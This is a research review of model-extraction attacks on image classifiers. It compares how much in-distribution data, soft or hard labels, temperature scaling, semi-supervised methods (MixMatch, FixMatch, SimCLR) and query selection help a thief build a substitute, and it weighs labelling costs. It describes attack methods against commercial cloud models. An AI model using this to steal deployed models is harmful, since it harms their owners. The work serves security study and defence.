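Shafran and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains from holding some of the victim's training data. They gave each attacker a fixed share of the training inputs and compared the substitute's accuracy with the victim's. One victim was a CIFAR-10 classifier. The other was trained on MNLI, a collection of about 390,000 sentence pairs, to judge whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

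| Share of the victim's training inputs | Substitute on CIFAR-10 | Substitute on MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.21% | 77.85% |
| 50% | 92.09% | 81.94% |
| Victim's own accuracy | 95.54% | 83.64% |

On CIFAR-10, increasing the attacker's share of the training data from a tenth to half cut the substitute's error rate from 20.8% to 7.9%, compared with 4.5% for the victim. On MNLI, a tenth of the data was enough to bring the substitute within six points of the victim. But a tenth of MNLI is about 39,000 examples, nearly eight times the 5,000 in a tenth of CIFAR-10. MNLI also has only three classes, so guessing would get about a third of the answers right.

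The same share of the training data helps an attacker more if they start from a pretrained network. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues reached 89.1% with a pretrained substitute and 5,000 of the victim's training images (10% of the set), ten points above Shafran and colleagues' result with the same number of images. A smaller network trained from scratch reached 72.3% with 5,000 images and still only 85.2% with 20,000 (40%).

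In Shafran and colleagues' experiments, once attackers held half the training data, further queries gained them at most 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 on MNLI. Substitutes scored about the same whether they were trained on the victim's soft labels, its hard labels or the true labels.

That seems to conflict with the large advantage of soft labels in the Knockoff Nets attacks. *Attackers Can Do Better* lists six papers that compared soft and hard labels, and all six found soft labels better. In five of them, the attacker queried the victim with images from other domains or with artificial images. For the victim's own training images, soft and hard labels differ much less, and both are close to the true labels.

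### The labelling-oracle argument

Shafran and colleagues argue from these results that stealing a model usually saves an attacker little. Attacks succeed mainly because the attacker has in-distribution data, which the study found to matter more than the policy for choosing queries. An attacker with enough of this data needs the victim only as a *labelling oracle*, a source of labels for inputs the attacker already has. Such an attacker could instead pay people to label the data and train a model without stealing anything, at a similar cost.

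The argument is persuasive for a task like CIFAR-10, where photographs are free and anyone can label them. It is weaker if an attacker can manage without in-distribution data, if the victim model's outputs contain more information than ordinary labels, or if ordinary labels are expensive. It also doesn't apply to an attacker doing reconnaissance, who wants the victim model's mistakes, which annotators can't provide.

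### Managing without in-distribution data

In *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2024) accept that a labelling oracle may save an attacker little, but argue that an attacker can do nearly as well with public photographs from elsewhere. Their attack, E³, uses a language model to compare the names of ImageNet's 1,000 classes with those of the victim's classes, and draws more photographs from the ImageNet classes with similar names. It trains the substitute on small, low-resolution crops before finishing at full resolution. The victim returns soft labels throughout.

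The experiments compared 100,000 ImageNet queries with 50,000 in-distribution queries, the number of images in each CIFAR training set. All the victim and substitute models in these results had the same architecture.

| Queries | CIFAR-10 (victim 94.97%) | CIFAR-100 (victim 77.33%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 in-distribution, full method | 95.48% | 78.37% |
| 100,000 from ImageNet, full method | 94.37% | 72.31% |
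| 50,000 in-distribution, no low-resolution stage | 94.11% | 75.95% |
| 100,000 from ImageNet, no low-resolution stage | 94.23% | 74.94% |

Without the low-resolution stage, the ImageNet attacker matched the attacker with in-distribution images on CIFAR-10 and was only a point behind on CIFAR-100. E³ also adjusts the substitute to the unlabelled test images it receives after deployment, which gives the ImageNet attacker some in-distribution data. This added only 0.02 points on CIFAR-10.

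These results weaken the claim that in-distribution data matters most, but they support the related claim that how the attacker chooses queries matters little. Choosing photographs by class name improved accuracy by only 0.37 points over choosing them at random from ImageNet. The number of queries seems to matter more. Oliynyk and colleagues cite an earlier attack by Correia-Silva and colleagues on a victim model trained on CIFAR-10, in which 269,000 queries from the same domain gave 90% accuracy and 3.4 million from other domains gave 94%.

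But ImageNet's content overlaps with CIFAR-10's, and Zhu and colleagues don't report how well a network would do if it learned from ImageNet's own labels without querying the victim. The attack also needs unaltered soft labels, since hard labels greatly weakened Atli and colleagues' similar attack on a CIFAR-10 victim. Shafran and colleagues' claim is therefore best supported when the victim returns hard labels, or when it gives false answers to out-of-distribution queries, as it does in some of their experiments.

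### What the victim's answers add to ordinary labels

Zhu and colleagues also ran Knockoff Nets with 50,000 in-distribution images and got 91.56% on CIFAR-10. E³ without its low-resolution stage got 94.11% from the same number. The main remaining difference in their description is *temperature scaling*, which makes the victim's less likely classes count for more in training. If the victim gives probability $p_k$ to class $k$, the attacker replaces it with

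$$\tilde p_k = \frac{p_k^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{j} p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

where the temperature $\tau$ is greater than 1, and softens the substitute's probabilities in the same way. Suppose the victim rates a photograph 0.98 cat, 0.015 dog and 0.005 frog. With $\tau = 10$, these become about 0.44, 0.29 and 0.26. The order of the classes stays the same, but the difference between dog and frog now has a noticeable effect on the loss. Zhu and colleagues used $\tau = 100$ for in-distribution queries and found that accuracy hardly changed for temperatures above 10.

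They present this as the first use of temperature scaling against a victim that reveals only its probabilities, but Jagielski and colleagues had used the same formula in 2019, with $\tau = 1.5$. The victim's outputs can contain useful information even for images it classifies with near certainty. The near-tie between label types in Shafran and colleagues' experiments may be partly due to how they trained their substitutes.

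The extra information still helps little when the attacker has the whole training set. E³'s best substitute was half a percentage point more accurate than its CIFAR-10 victim and one point more accurate than its CIFAR-100 victim. Those victims were trained on ordinary labels, so their accuracy is roughly what the attacker could have reached without stealing. Some of the improvement may also come from the low-resolution stage, which doesn't need a victim.

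An attacker could gain more from a victim trained on far more data than the attacker has. Jagielski and colleagues tested this with the 193-million-weight model trained on a billion Instagram photographs. Its top prediction was correct for 84.2% of ImageNet images. The attacker had all 1.3 million ImageNet training photographs but requested the victim's labels for only a tenth of them, about 130,000.

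To make use of the other photographs, the researchers added a *rotation loss*. They showed the substitute each photograph in four positions, turned by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and trained a second output layer to tell which position it was in. The loss for $N$ photographs is

$$L_R = \frac{1}{4N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{4} H\big(\hat r(R_j(x_i)),\, j\big)$$

where $R_j$ turns the image to position $j$, $\hat r$ is the substitute's prediction of the position, and $H$ is the cross-entropy. The attacker turned the photographs and so knows the right answers without asking anyone. To tell that a photograph of a dog is upside down, the network has to recognise something about dogs, and the layers that learn this are the same ones it uses for classification.

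With ordinary ImageNet labels for the 130,000 photographs, the network reached 61.2% accuracy. Adding the rotation loss raised this to 62.5%. Replacing the ordinary labels with the victim's answers raised it a further two points, to 64.5%. Jagielski and colleagues compare gains of this size with progress across the research field, where the best ImageNet score was then rising by about one point a year.

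Yet the victim was almost 22 points more accurate than the network trained on ordinary labels, and training on the victim's answers closed only about a tenth of that gap. The answers were somewhat more useful to the attacker than the public labels, but they passed on little of the benefit of the victim's training on a billion photographs. Some of the remaining gap must be due to the small number of labelled images. But even with answers for all 1.3 million images, the larger substitute's top-5 accuracy stayed about three points below the victim's 97.2%.

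The victim's outputs were still more useful than ordinary labels when it returned only its five highest probabilities. With a tenth of the labels and no rotation loss, the larger substitute then reached a top-5 accuracy of 85.0%, compared with 84.8% when the victim returned all 1,000 probabilities and 83.5% when the substitute was trained on ordinary labels.

### What labels cost

Shafran and colleagues estimate that labelling all of CIFAR-10 would cost $2,000 to $2,400, or three to four cents an image. Human labels may now be cheaper. Wring's *SageMaker Ground Truth* (2026), a guide to Amazon's labelling service, gives a starting price of 1.2 cents a label. At that price, 60,000 labels would cost $720. This is only a rough check, because the figure comes from a company blog and is a starting price, not a typical one.

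A model's answers cost much less. In an example from AWS's *Amazon Rekognition* price list, the first million images a month cost a tenth of a cent each, so 60,000 answers would cost $60. Even at Wring's price, a thief would save more than 90% of the labelling bill, but that saving is at most about $2,300.

The thief also has to train a model. Jagielski and colleagues say that finding the right architecture and training settings often costs more than the final training run, and copying the victim's answers doesn't reveal those settings. Zhu and colleagues say that sophisticated extraction methods can take more expertise than training a model from scratch.

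The saving grows with the number of labels. At three to four cents each, human labels for ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs would cost roughly $43,000 to $52,000, compared with about $1,240 for answers at Amazon's rate. The human labels would probably cost even more, because choosing among 1,000 classes, including many breeds of dog, takes longer than choosing among ten.

Specialist labels are the clearest exception to the argument. Shafran and colleagues name medical data as a case where it may fail, but they don't price the labels. Suppose, for illustration, that an eye specialist charges $150 an hour and grades one retinal scan a minute. Labels for 10,000 scans would then cost $25,000, or $75,000 if three specialists graded every scan to catch mistakes. A medical service would no doubt charge more than a tenth of a cent per answer, but even at 50 cents, getting the same labels from it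 would cost $5,000.

Only an attacker who already has the scans could make this saving. That rules out most outsiders, but a chain of clinics or a rival maker of diagnostic software might have plenty of scans and too few specialists to grade them. For either, the victim model would be a valuable labelling oracle in Shafran and colleagues' sense.

### Why substitutes don't fully match their victims

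An attacker doing reconnaissance wants a copy that agrees with the victim model, but Jagielski and colleagues' Fashion-MNIST experiment showed that even a complete training set can't guarantee this. Two networks trained on the same data can differ because each starts from random weights and learns from the data in a random order, and many different settings of the weights fit the same labels about equally well. These networks tend to agree on a typical shirt but may disagree on a garment that looks half like a shirt and half like a coat.

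The experiment supports this explanation. The victim was easiest to match on the images most typical of their class. Agreement was much lower on images unlike the training data.

| Images | Different random choices | Same random choices as the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 93.4% | 93.7% |
| Adversarial examples | 67.1% | 73.6% |
| Random noise | 60.2% | 65.7% |

The researchers made the adversarial examples by changing each pixel's brightness by up to a tenth of its range in the direction that most increased the victim's loss. This pushes images towards the boundaries between classes, where small differences between networks matter most. Even in the right-hand column, where the graphics chip's arithmetic was the only remaining source of randomness, the substitutes disagreed with the victim on more than a quarter of these images.

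Agreement on ordinary test images also hides how few of the victim's mistakes a substitute learns. If the victim's accuracy is $a$, and the substitute matches a share $m_c$ of its correct predictions and $m_w$ of its incorrect ones, then

$$\text{Fidelity} = a\,m_c + (1-a)\,m_w$$

Oliynyk and colleagues' strongest substitute against the CIFAR-10 victim with 93.6% accuracy matches 98.4% of the victim's correct predictions and 21.1% of its incorrect ones. Its overall fidelity is $0.936 \times 0.984 + 0.064 \times 0.211$, or about 93.5%. The incorrect predictions have little effect on this total because they are only 6.4% of all predictions. A substitute can therefore score well on fidelity while missing most of the errors that an attacker doing reconnaissance wants to find.

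More training data doesn't necessarily help with those mistakes. Applying the same formula to Oliynyk and colleagues' scores for a smaller pretrained substitute against the same victim gives the share of the victim's mistakes that the substitute copied.

| Source of the queries | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 45,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The victim's own training images | 41% | 36% | 35% | 36% | 30% |
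| CINIC-10 | 37% | 38% | 38% | 42% | 43% |

The substitute copied a smaller share of the victim's mistakes when the attacker had more of the victim's own training images, and a larger share when the attacker had more CINIC-10 images. This is probably because the victim makes more mistakes on unfamiliar images than on its own training images, so the labels it gives CINIC-10 images contain more errors for the substitute to learn.

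The attacker using CINIC-10 also reproduced more of the other two victims' mistakes. With 45,000 queries, it reproduced 43% against 23% for the smallest victim, and 47% against 44% for the pretrained one. The victim in the table made only 639 mistakes on the test images, so small differences between its entries mean little, but the gap at 45,000 queries is about 85 images. The CINIC-10 attacker still agreed with this victim less often overall, on 89.6% of test images against 93.4%.

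How the attacker trains the substitute matters too. A small network trained from scratch on 45,000 of the victim's training images copied 48% of the victim's mistakes, more than twice the share copied by the strongest pretrained substitute. The victim was also trained from scratch, and Oliynyk and colleagues suggest that models trained in the same way make similar errors. But the small network was six percentage points less accurate than the pretrained one, so some of the shared mistakes may be on images that are hard for any weaker model. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks that use models' explanations of their answers, recommends plotting fidelity against the number of queries instead of reporting only final accuracy. Plotting fidelity separately for the victim's correct and incorrect predictions would be even more useful for judging reconnaissance.

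A substitute with imperfect fidelity can still be useful for reconnaissance. An attacker can use it to craft several adversarial examples, and only some of them need to fool the victim. In Pal and colleagues' experiments, more than 80% of the examples fooled the victim. Oliynyk and colleagues managed at most 16%, which they attribute to a method that makes only minute changes to each image. Imperfect copying is a bigger problem when the attacker wants to work out whether a particular record was in the training data, because that relies on the victim's exact confidence in the record, which agreement on the top class doesn't measure.

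An attacker who needs a closer match can try to recover the victim's weights directly, which avoids the randomness of training. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) describes such an attack, which uses only hard labels but requires the attacker to know the victim's architecture. It aims for a network whose raw outputs are the victim's multiplied by a fixed positive number. This scaling doesn't change which class scores highest, so a perfect result would reproduce all the victim's hard labels, including the wrong ones.

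## How semi-supervised learning replaces queries with unlabelled data

Most of the substitutes described so far learned only from images that the attacker sent to the victim. Semi-supervised learning also uses the attacker's unlabelled images. On CIFAR-10, with 250 queries, this has raised a substitute's accuracy from about 53% to about 88%.

### When unlabelled images help

An attacker can learn from unlabelled photographs which kinds of input are common and which are rare, but not which class each photograph belongs to. This helps only if the classes are related to how the inputs are distributed. The *cluster assumption* is that inputs close to each other usually share a class. The *low-density assumption* is that the boundaries between classes run through regions with few inputs. The two assumptions are nearly equivalent, because a boundary through a crowded region would separate close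 neighbours.

Suppose an attacker has 1,000 photographs and can describe each with a single number. The 500 cats lie evenly between 0 and 4, and the 500 dogs lie evenly between 6 and 10. The attacker queries two photographs, and the victim labels the one at 0 "cat" and the one at 6 "dog". A simple classifier trained on these answers puts the boundary halfway, at 3, and misclassifies the 125 cats between 3 and 4 as dogs. If the attacker instead lets each label spread from neighbour to neighbour, "cat" spreads up to 4 and "dog" spreads up to 10. Neither label crosses the gap between 4 and 6, so two queries are enough to label all 1,000 photographs correctly.

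Suppose the victim separates kittens, the photographs below 2, from all other animals. It labels the photograph at 0 "kitten" and the one at 6 "other". The simple classifier, with its boundary at 3, mislabels 125 adult cats as kittens. Spreading the labels mislabels all 250. Using the unlabelled photographs doubles the errors because the true boundary runs through the middle of a cluster.

It is harder to say what "close" means for real images. Compared pixel by pixel, two photographs of cats may differ as much as a photograph of a cat and one of a dog. Many methods get around this by altering images in ways that shouldn't change their class, such as flipping or shifting them, and training the network to give the same answer for each version. Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, call this *consistency regularisation*. Choosing the alterations requires some knowledge of the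 task. For example, Sohn and colleagues don't flip images from SVHN, a collection of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers, because a mirrored 2 is no longer a proper 2.

*Active learning*, the approach behind ActiveThief, is also meant to need few labels, but the attacker chooses which images to label and trains only on those. Semi-supervised learning can start from any 250 labelled images, and its gains come from the unlabelled ones. Jagielski and colleagues describe the two approaches as complementary, since an attacker can choose the best images to query and still train on the rest.

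### MixMatch

Berthelot and colleagues introduced MixMatch in 2019, and Jagielski and colleagues soon used it for model extraction. MixMatch trains a network on small batches that contain both labelled and unlabelled images.

The attacker first makes a randomly flipped and shifted copy of each labelled image, and $m$ such copies of each unlabelled image, usually two. The substitute predicts class probabilities for all the copies $u^{(1)},\dots,u^{(m)}$ of an unlabelled image, and the attacker averages them:

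$$\bar q = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\hat f\big(u^{(j)}\big)$$

If the substitute's probabilities are 0.6 cat, 0.3 dog and 0.1 frog for one copy, and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 for the other, their average is 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10. The attacker then makes each $q_k$ proportional to $\bar q_k^{\,1/\tau}$. This is the temperature formula that Zhu and colleagues used to soften a victim's answers, but here $\tau$ is less than 1, which sharpens the average instead. With the usual value of 0.5, it becomes about 0.70 cat, 0.28 dog and 0.02 frog.

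MixMatch applies the low-density assumption through sharpening. An image near a boundary gets an uncertain prediction, and sharpening trains the network to be more certain about it. If many unlabelled images lie near the boundary, the network can most easily become more certain about all of them by moving the boundary to a region with fewer images.

Next, the attacker blends pairs of images and their labels, a technique called MixUp. For two images $x_1$ and $x_2$ with labels or guesses $y_1$ and $y_2$,

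$$x' = w\,x_1 + (1-w)\,x_2 \qquad y' = w\,y_1 + (1-w)\,y_2$$

where $w$ is a random weight between 0.5 and 1. If $w$ is 0.8 and the second image is a labelled truck, the result is a cat photograph with a faint truck over it. Its label is about 0.56 cat, 0.23 dog, 0.02 frog and 0.20 truck. Blending makes it harder for the network to memorise the few labelled images, and trains it to change its predictions gradually from one image to another.

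Finally, the network trains on a loss with two parts. If $X'$ contains the blended images that started out labelled, and $U'$ those that started out unlabelled, then

$$L = \frac{1}{|X'|}\sum_{(x,y)\in X'} H\big(\hat f(x),\,y\big) \;+\; \beta\,\frac{1}{K|U'|}\sum_{(u,q)\in U'}\big\lVert q-\hat f(u)\big\rVert^2$$

where $H$ is the cross-entropy, $K$ is the number of classes and $\beta$ sets how much the guesses count. The second part uses squared error because many of the guesses are wrong. The squared error for one image can't exceed 2, while the cross-entropy can grow without limit, so a confident wrong guess does less damage. Training usually starts with a small $\beta$ and increases it as the guesses improve.

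### Rotation loss and FixMatch

MixMatch can reinforce a network's mistakes because the network learns from labels it guessed. The rotation loss that Jagielski and colleagues used against the model trained on Instagram photographs avoids this because it uses no guessed labels.

The benefit of the rotation loss depended on the size of the substitute network. With the victim's answers for a tenth of ImageNet, the loss raised the larger substitute's top-5 accuracy from 84.8% to 86.2%, but the smaller one's by only 0.05 points. The larger substitute gained about as much from using the victim's answers instead of ordinary labels.

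FixMatch does use guessed labels, but only the confident ones. The attacker makes two copies of each unlabelled image: a weak copy $a(u)$, with small flips and shifts, and a strong copy $A(u)$, with heavy distortions. The substitute classifies the weak copy. If its highest probability reaches a threshold $\theta$, the top class $c(u)$ becomes the pseudo-label for the strong copy:

$$L_U = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u\in U}\mathbb{1}\Big[\max_k \hat f(a(u))_k \ge \theta\Big]\; H\big(\hat f(A(u)),\,c(u)\big)$$

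Sohn and colleagues set $\theta$ to 0.95 and add this loss to the ordinary loss on the labelled images. If the substitute gives the weak copy a 0.97 probability of being a cat, it learns to classify the strong copy as a cat. If the probability is only 0.80, it skips the image for now. Few images pass the threshold early in training, and more do as the network improves, so the substitute learns from the easy images first without anyone having to sort them.

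The strong distortions matter as much as the threshold. When Sohn and colleagues used only weakly distorted copies, accuracy on CIFAR-10 peaked at 45% and then collapsed to 12%. Pseudo-labelling without the two kinds of copy reached only 50% with 250 labels, while FixMatch reached 95%. A network learns little from its own guess about the same image, but to recognise a badly distorted cat as a cat, it has to find features that survive the distortion.

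### Contrastive pretraining

An attacker can also use the unlabelled images before sending any queries. SimCLR, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a network to recognise when two altered views come from the same photograph. The network turns each view into a list of numbers, $z$. For one view $z_i$ and its partner $z_i'$, the loss is

$$\ell_i = -\log\frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_i')/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau\big)}$$

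where the sum covers every other view in the batch, including the partner. The function $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. Suppose there are two unrelated views, each with a similarity of 0.1, and $\tau$ is 0.5. The loss is 1.10 if the partner's similarity is also 0.1, and 0.34 if it is 0.9. Training therefore pulls the two views of a photograph together and pushes other photographs away. Photographs of similar things tend to end up near each other, which gives the attacker the clusters that the raw pixels lacked.

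*Improving Low-Budget Semi-Supervised Approaches for Model Extraction Attacks* (Genç, 2024) bases an attack on this method. The attacker trains a SimCLR network on the unlabelled images, queries the victim with a small selection of them, and fine-tunes the network on the victim's hard labels. This first substitute then labels the remaining images. If its confidence in a prediction is above 0.98, that prediction becomes the image's pseudo-label. Otherwise the attacker copies the label of the most similar already-labelled image. The attacker then trains the final substitute on all of these labels.

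### Extraction with a few hundred queries

In Jagielski and colleagues' experiments, the attacker had all of the victim's training images (50,000 for CIFAR-10 and 73,257 for SVHN) but not their labels. The victim returned probabilities for the images the attacker queried. The test images were separate from the training images.

Genç's attacker also held the victim's training images without labels, but Genç used other images as queries in the main experiment. For CIFAR-10, Genç used up to 4,000 of the 10,000 test images as queries and measured accuracy on the other 6,000. A second experiment took the queries from the victim's training set, as Jagielski and colleagues had. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results, for which Jagielski and colleagues' victim had 95.75% accuracy and Genç's had 94.40%.

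| Queries | Jagielski and colleagues, supervised | Jagielski and colleagues, MixMatch | Genç, supervised | Genç, new images as queries | Genç, training images as queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 53.35% | 87.98% | 48.78% | 86.00% | 87.68% |
| 1,000 | 73.47% | 90.63% | 68.99% | 90.35% | 90.36% |
| 4,000 | 86.51% | 93.29% | 83.93% | 91.93% | 92.50% |

MixMatch did better with 250 queries than supervised training did with 4,000, so the unlabelled images saved this attacker at least 3,750 queries. They helped less as the number of queries grew, adding 35 points at 250 queries and 7 at 4,000.

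Genç's unlabelled pool may have included some of the images used to test the substitutes. Genç describes the pool as the entire CIFAR-10 dataset, which would include the 6,000 test images. The pseudo-labelling stage used only 50,000 unlabelled images, the size of the training set, so any overlap probably affects only the SimCLR stage. In that stage, the network would have trained on the test images without their labels, which might raise the scores slightly but can't explain a gain of 37 points.

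Most of that gain came from the contrastive pretraining. With 250 queries, the first substitute already scored 84.95%, and pseudo-labelling added only about one point.

Genç's two experiments also help show how much an attacker gains from querying the victim with its own training images instead of new images of the same kind, which Oliynyk and colleagues' comparison of image sources left open. The gain was 1.7 points at 250 queries, nothing at 1,000 and 0.6 points at 4,000. A victim with 94.4% accuracy would mislabel about 14 of 250 new images and almost none of the images it was trained on, so a small gain is expected. The small gain suggests that the large gap between CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10 queries came mostly from how closely the images resembled the victim's data. However, Genç's unlabelled pool contained the training images both times, so the experiments don't test an attacker who has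 none of them.

Genç argues that the method beats MixMatch because its substitutes come closer to their victim's accuracy. At 250 queries they fall 6.7 points short, compared with 7.8 for MixMatch. But Genç's victim was less accurate, and MixMatch's substitutes had higher accuracy at every budget in the table. Genç also used a much larger network than Jagielski and colleagues. Still, Genç's attacker received only hard labels and came within a point of MixMatch at 250 and 1,000 queries. Hard labels reduced accuracy much more for attackers using photographs of other things.

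The results on SVHN favour MixMatch more clearly.

| Queries | Jagielski and colleagues, supervised | Jagielski and colleagues, MixMatch | Genç, supervised | Genç, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 79.25% | 95.82% | Not given | Not given |
| 1,000 | 89.47% | 96.87% | 70.87% | 80.29% |
| 4,000 | 94.25% | 97.07% | 84.00% | 90.27% |
| Victim's accuracy | 97.36% | 97.36% | 94.90% | 94.90% |

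At 2,000 queries, Genç's first substitute scored 76.1%, worse than the 78.6% from supervised training. The image alterations may be the reason. Genç lists flipping among SimCLR's standard alterations, and learning to treat a digit and its mirror image as the same thing is unhelpful for recognising digits. Cropping could also cause problems, because the pictures often include parts of neighbouring digits.

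In the 2025 experiments by Oliynyk and colleagues, the attacker had a pretrained network but used no unlabelled images. With 1,000 hard labels for the victim's training images and their best method of choosing queries, the substitute reached 84.5%. Genç's substitute, which also learned from unlabelled images, reached 90.4% with the same number of hard labels for the same kind of images. The networks and victims differed, but the unlabelled images probably account for much of the six-point gap.

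Genç also tried the attack on a public model that detects diseases in chest X-rays. The attacker's X-rays came from a different collection, taken from children in Guangzhou. The attacker queried the victim with 600 of them and left 4,616 unlabelled. Pseudo-labelling raised the substitute's accuracy in recognising pneumonia from 85.7% to 88.8%, or about 19 more of the 624 test images. The 600 queries contained equal numbers of healthy and pneumonia cases, which an attacker without labels couldn't have arranged.

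### Choosing the queries as well

With very few labels, the choice of which images to label matters a great deal. Sohn and colleagues trained FixMatch on CIFAR-10 with one labelled image per class. Median accuracy was 78% when they chose ten typical images, 65% with ten of middling typicality, and 10% with ten outliers, which is no better than guessing. They ranked the images using the full set of labels, so an attacker couldn't copy the procedure, but the result suggests that an attacker with a tiny budget should query typical images. Many active-learning rules instead pick the images that are hardest for the substitute to classify. Genç's selection rule is better suited to small budgets, because it favours images that resemble many others in the pool but not each other.

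In *ShrewdAttack*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2023) combined the two approaches to attack two classifiers they had trained on Microsoft's Azure platform, one for six kinds of scenery and the other for ten kinds of clothing. The attacker first groups similar images and keeps a sample from each group, which cut one pool from 16,450 images to 3,786. A pretrained substitute then classifies these in five rounds. The attacker queries the victim only with the images that the substitute classifies with low confidence. For images that the substitute classifies with high confidence, the attacker trains it to match a running average of its earlier predictions.

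The scenery attack used 1,204 queries and reached 91% accuracy, compared with 94.7% for the victim. The clothing attack used 2,150 queries and reached 86.7%, compared with 91% for the victim. Liu and colleagues report these budgets as shares of the attacker's own images, 7.3% and 5.3%. Each victim was trained on only 5,000 images, so the attacks used 0.24 and 0.43 queries per training image. MixMatch used 0.005 with its smallest budget on CIFAR-10.

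Liu and colleagues report that choosing images from each group, rather than at random, improved accuracy by 2.7 points on scenery and 4.7 on clothing. Every score they report for a substitute model is a multiple of a third of a percentage point, which is consistent with a test set of 300 images. If so, the gain on scenery is eight more images classified correctly.

Liu and colleagues also found that unlabelled images helped only in small numbers, and reduced accuracy when they outnumbered the labelled ones. In the MixMatch experiment, unlabelled images still helped greatly at a ratio of about 200 to 1. The results probably differ because Liu and colleagues' substitute used only unlabelled images it could already classify, and compared its predictions with its own earlier ones. FixMatch also uses confident predictions, but its strong distortions of the images give the network something new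 to learn.

In *SwiftThief*, Lee, Han and Lee also use contrastive learning to train a substitute on both queried and unqueried images. *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge* describes a similar attack on commercial services run by Azure and Clarifai. The attacker pretrains the substitute on unlabelled images, then queries the service with the ones the substitute is least certain about. An attack on a service that detects sexual images took 1,800 queries and cost $2.16.

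### Public encoders and mismatched images

An attacker with no suitable pool of images can use a public pretrained network instead. In *Examining the Threat Landscape*, Raj and Varma (2025) used a vision transformer with about 300 million weights, pretrained on 14 million labelled images. Their attacker sent 5,000 ImageNet photographs to each victim, received only hard labels, and trained only the last layer of the network. Against a CIFAR-10 victim built on the same public network, the substitute agreed with the victim on 94.3% of test images and reached 94.5% accuracy. The attack used no semi-supervised learning and no images from the victim's dataset.

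Raj and Varma conclude that victims built on large pretrained networks are easier to steal. Their main evidence is that the substitute's agreement with the victim fell to 73.2% when the victim was a smaller network, ResNet-18. But they had trained only that victim's last layer, and its accuracy was 80.7%. When they trained all the layers of three larger ResNets, the substitute agreed with them on 93% to 94% of CIFAR-10 images, at least as often as with a fully trained medium-sized transformer. The results for classifiers of 67 indoor scenes support their conclusion better, with agreement of 41% to 49% for fully trained ResNets and 54% to 56% for transformers.

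The public network helped much less when there were many classes. Even against victims built on the same network, agreement was only 60.5% for indoor scenes and 62.9% for 256 kinds of object. Five thousand queries give fewer than 20 answers per object class, and most of the photographs show none of those objects. To copy a model with many classes, an attacker still needs either more queries or images from the right domain.

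The unlabelled images don't have to match the victim's data exactly. STL-10 has labelled images in ten classes and 100,000 unlabelled images, some of which show things outside those classes. With 1,000 true labels, Sohn and colleagues reached 89.6% accuracy with MixMatch, and 92.0% or 94.8% with FixMatch, depending on how the images were distorted. They didn't repeat the test without the images from outside the ten classes, so it isn't clear how much these reduced accuracy. MixMatch assigns every such image to one of the ten classes, FixMatch does so only when the substitute is confident, and contrastive pretraining doesn't label them.

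Liu and colleagues tested a looser match by giving the attacker only images found through Google searches. Accuracy fell from 91% to 88.3% on scenery and from 86.7% to 84% on clothing. The search results replaced both the queried and the unqueried images, so the test doesn't show which replacement mattered more. The drop on clothing was small even though the victim model was confident about only 30% of a sample of the search results.

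### Labelling 250 images by hand

Someone who never queries the victim can use the same methods. Sohn and colleagues trained FixMatch and MixMatch on ordinary human labels, using the same network design as Jagielski and colleagues' victims and substitutes, so the results can be compared directly.

| Task and number of labels | MixMatch with the victim's answers | MixMatch with true labels | FixMatch with true labels | Victim's accuracy |
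|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 250 | 87.98% | 88.95% | 94.93% | 95.75% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | 93.29% | 93.58% | 95.74% | 95.75% |
| SVHN, 250 | 95.82% | 96.02% | 97.52% | 97.36% |
| SVHN, 1,000 | 96.87% | 96.50% | 97.72% | 97.36% |

The victim's answers worked about as well as true labels. MixMatch's results with the two kinds of label differed by a point or less, with true labels doing slightly better on CIFAR-10. The learning method mattered far more than the source of the labels. With 250 true labels, FixMatch came within a point of the CIFAR-10 victim and slightly surpassed the SVHN one. An attacker using FixMatch with the victim's answers would probably do about as well, but an attacker who already had those true labels would not need to query the victim.

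If a human label costs $c_h$ and an answer from the victim costs $c_v$, an attacker who needs $n$ labels saves $n(c_h - c_v)$ by querying the victim instead of paying people. At four cents per human label and a tenth of a cent per answer, the attacker saves $1,950 on 50,000 images but only $9.75 on 250, which one person could label in about 21 minutes at five seconds per image. By reducing the number of labels needed, semi-supervised learning makes extraction cheaper but also removes most of the reason for it. This strengthens Shafran and colleagues' argument that a labelling oracle saves an attacker little, at least for tasks with a few everyday classes and plenty of free images.

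The saving is larger when there are many classes. On CIFAR-100, FixMatch reached 51% accuracy with 400 labels, 72% with 2,500 and 77% with 10,000. On ImageNet, it reached 71.5% with about 130,000 labels. Those labels would cost $3,900 to $5,200 at three to four cents each, while the same number of answers from a victim would cost about $130. The cheaper answers don't necessarily produce a better model, though. Jagielski and colleagues' best substitute reached only 64.5%, even though it was trained with the rotation loss on the same number of answers from a far more accurate victim.

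Semi-supervised learning may weaken the exception for specialist labels, because an attacker who needs fewer labels saves less by querying the victim. At the illustrative rates used earlier for retinal scans, $2.50 for a specialist's label and 50 cents for a query, querying would save $20,000 on 10,000 scans but only $1,200 on 600. For many medical tasks, however, 600 labels may not be enough. The grades of diabetic eye disease, for instance, divide a gradual decline into stages. The boundaries between stages probably run through crowded regions, as in the kitten example, so unlabelled scans would help less and the attacker would need more labels. An attacker with many scans and few specialists would therefore still have a reason to query the victim.

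For some tasks, an outsider can't produce correct labels, however much they spend. A content-moderation service may follow its own unpublished rules about which images to block, and a credit model learns from records of who repaid their loans. The attacker can guess labels for 250 images or loan applications, but only the victim's answers show which images the service blocks or what the repayment records imply about an applicant.

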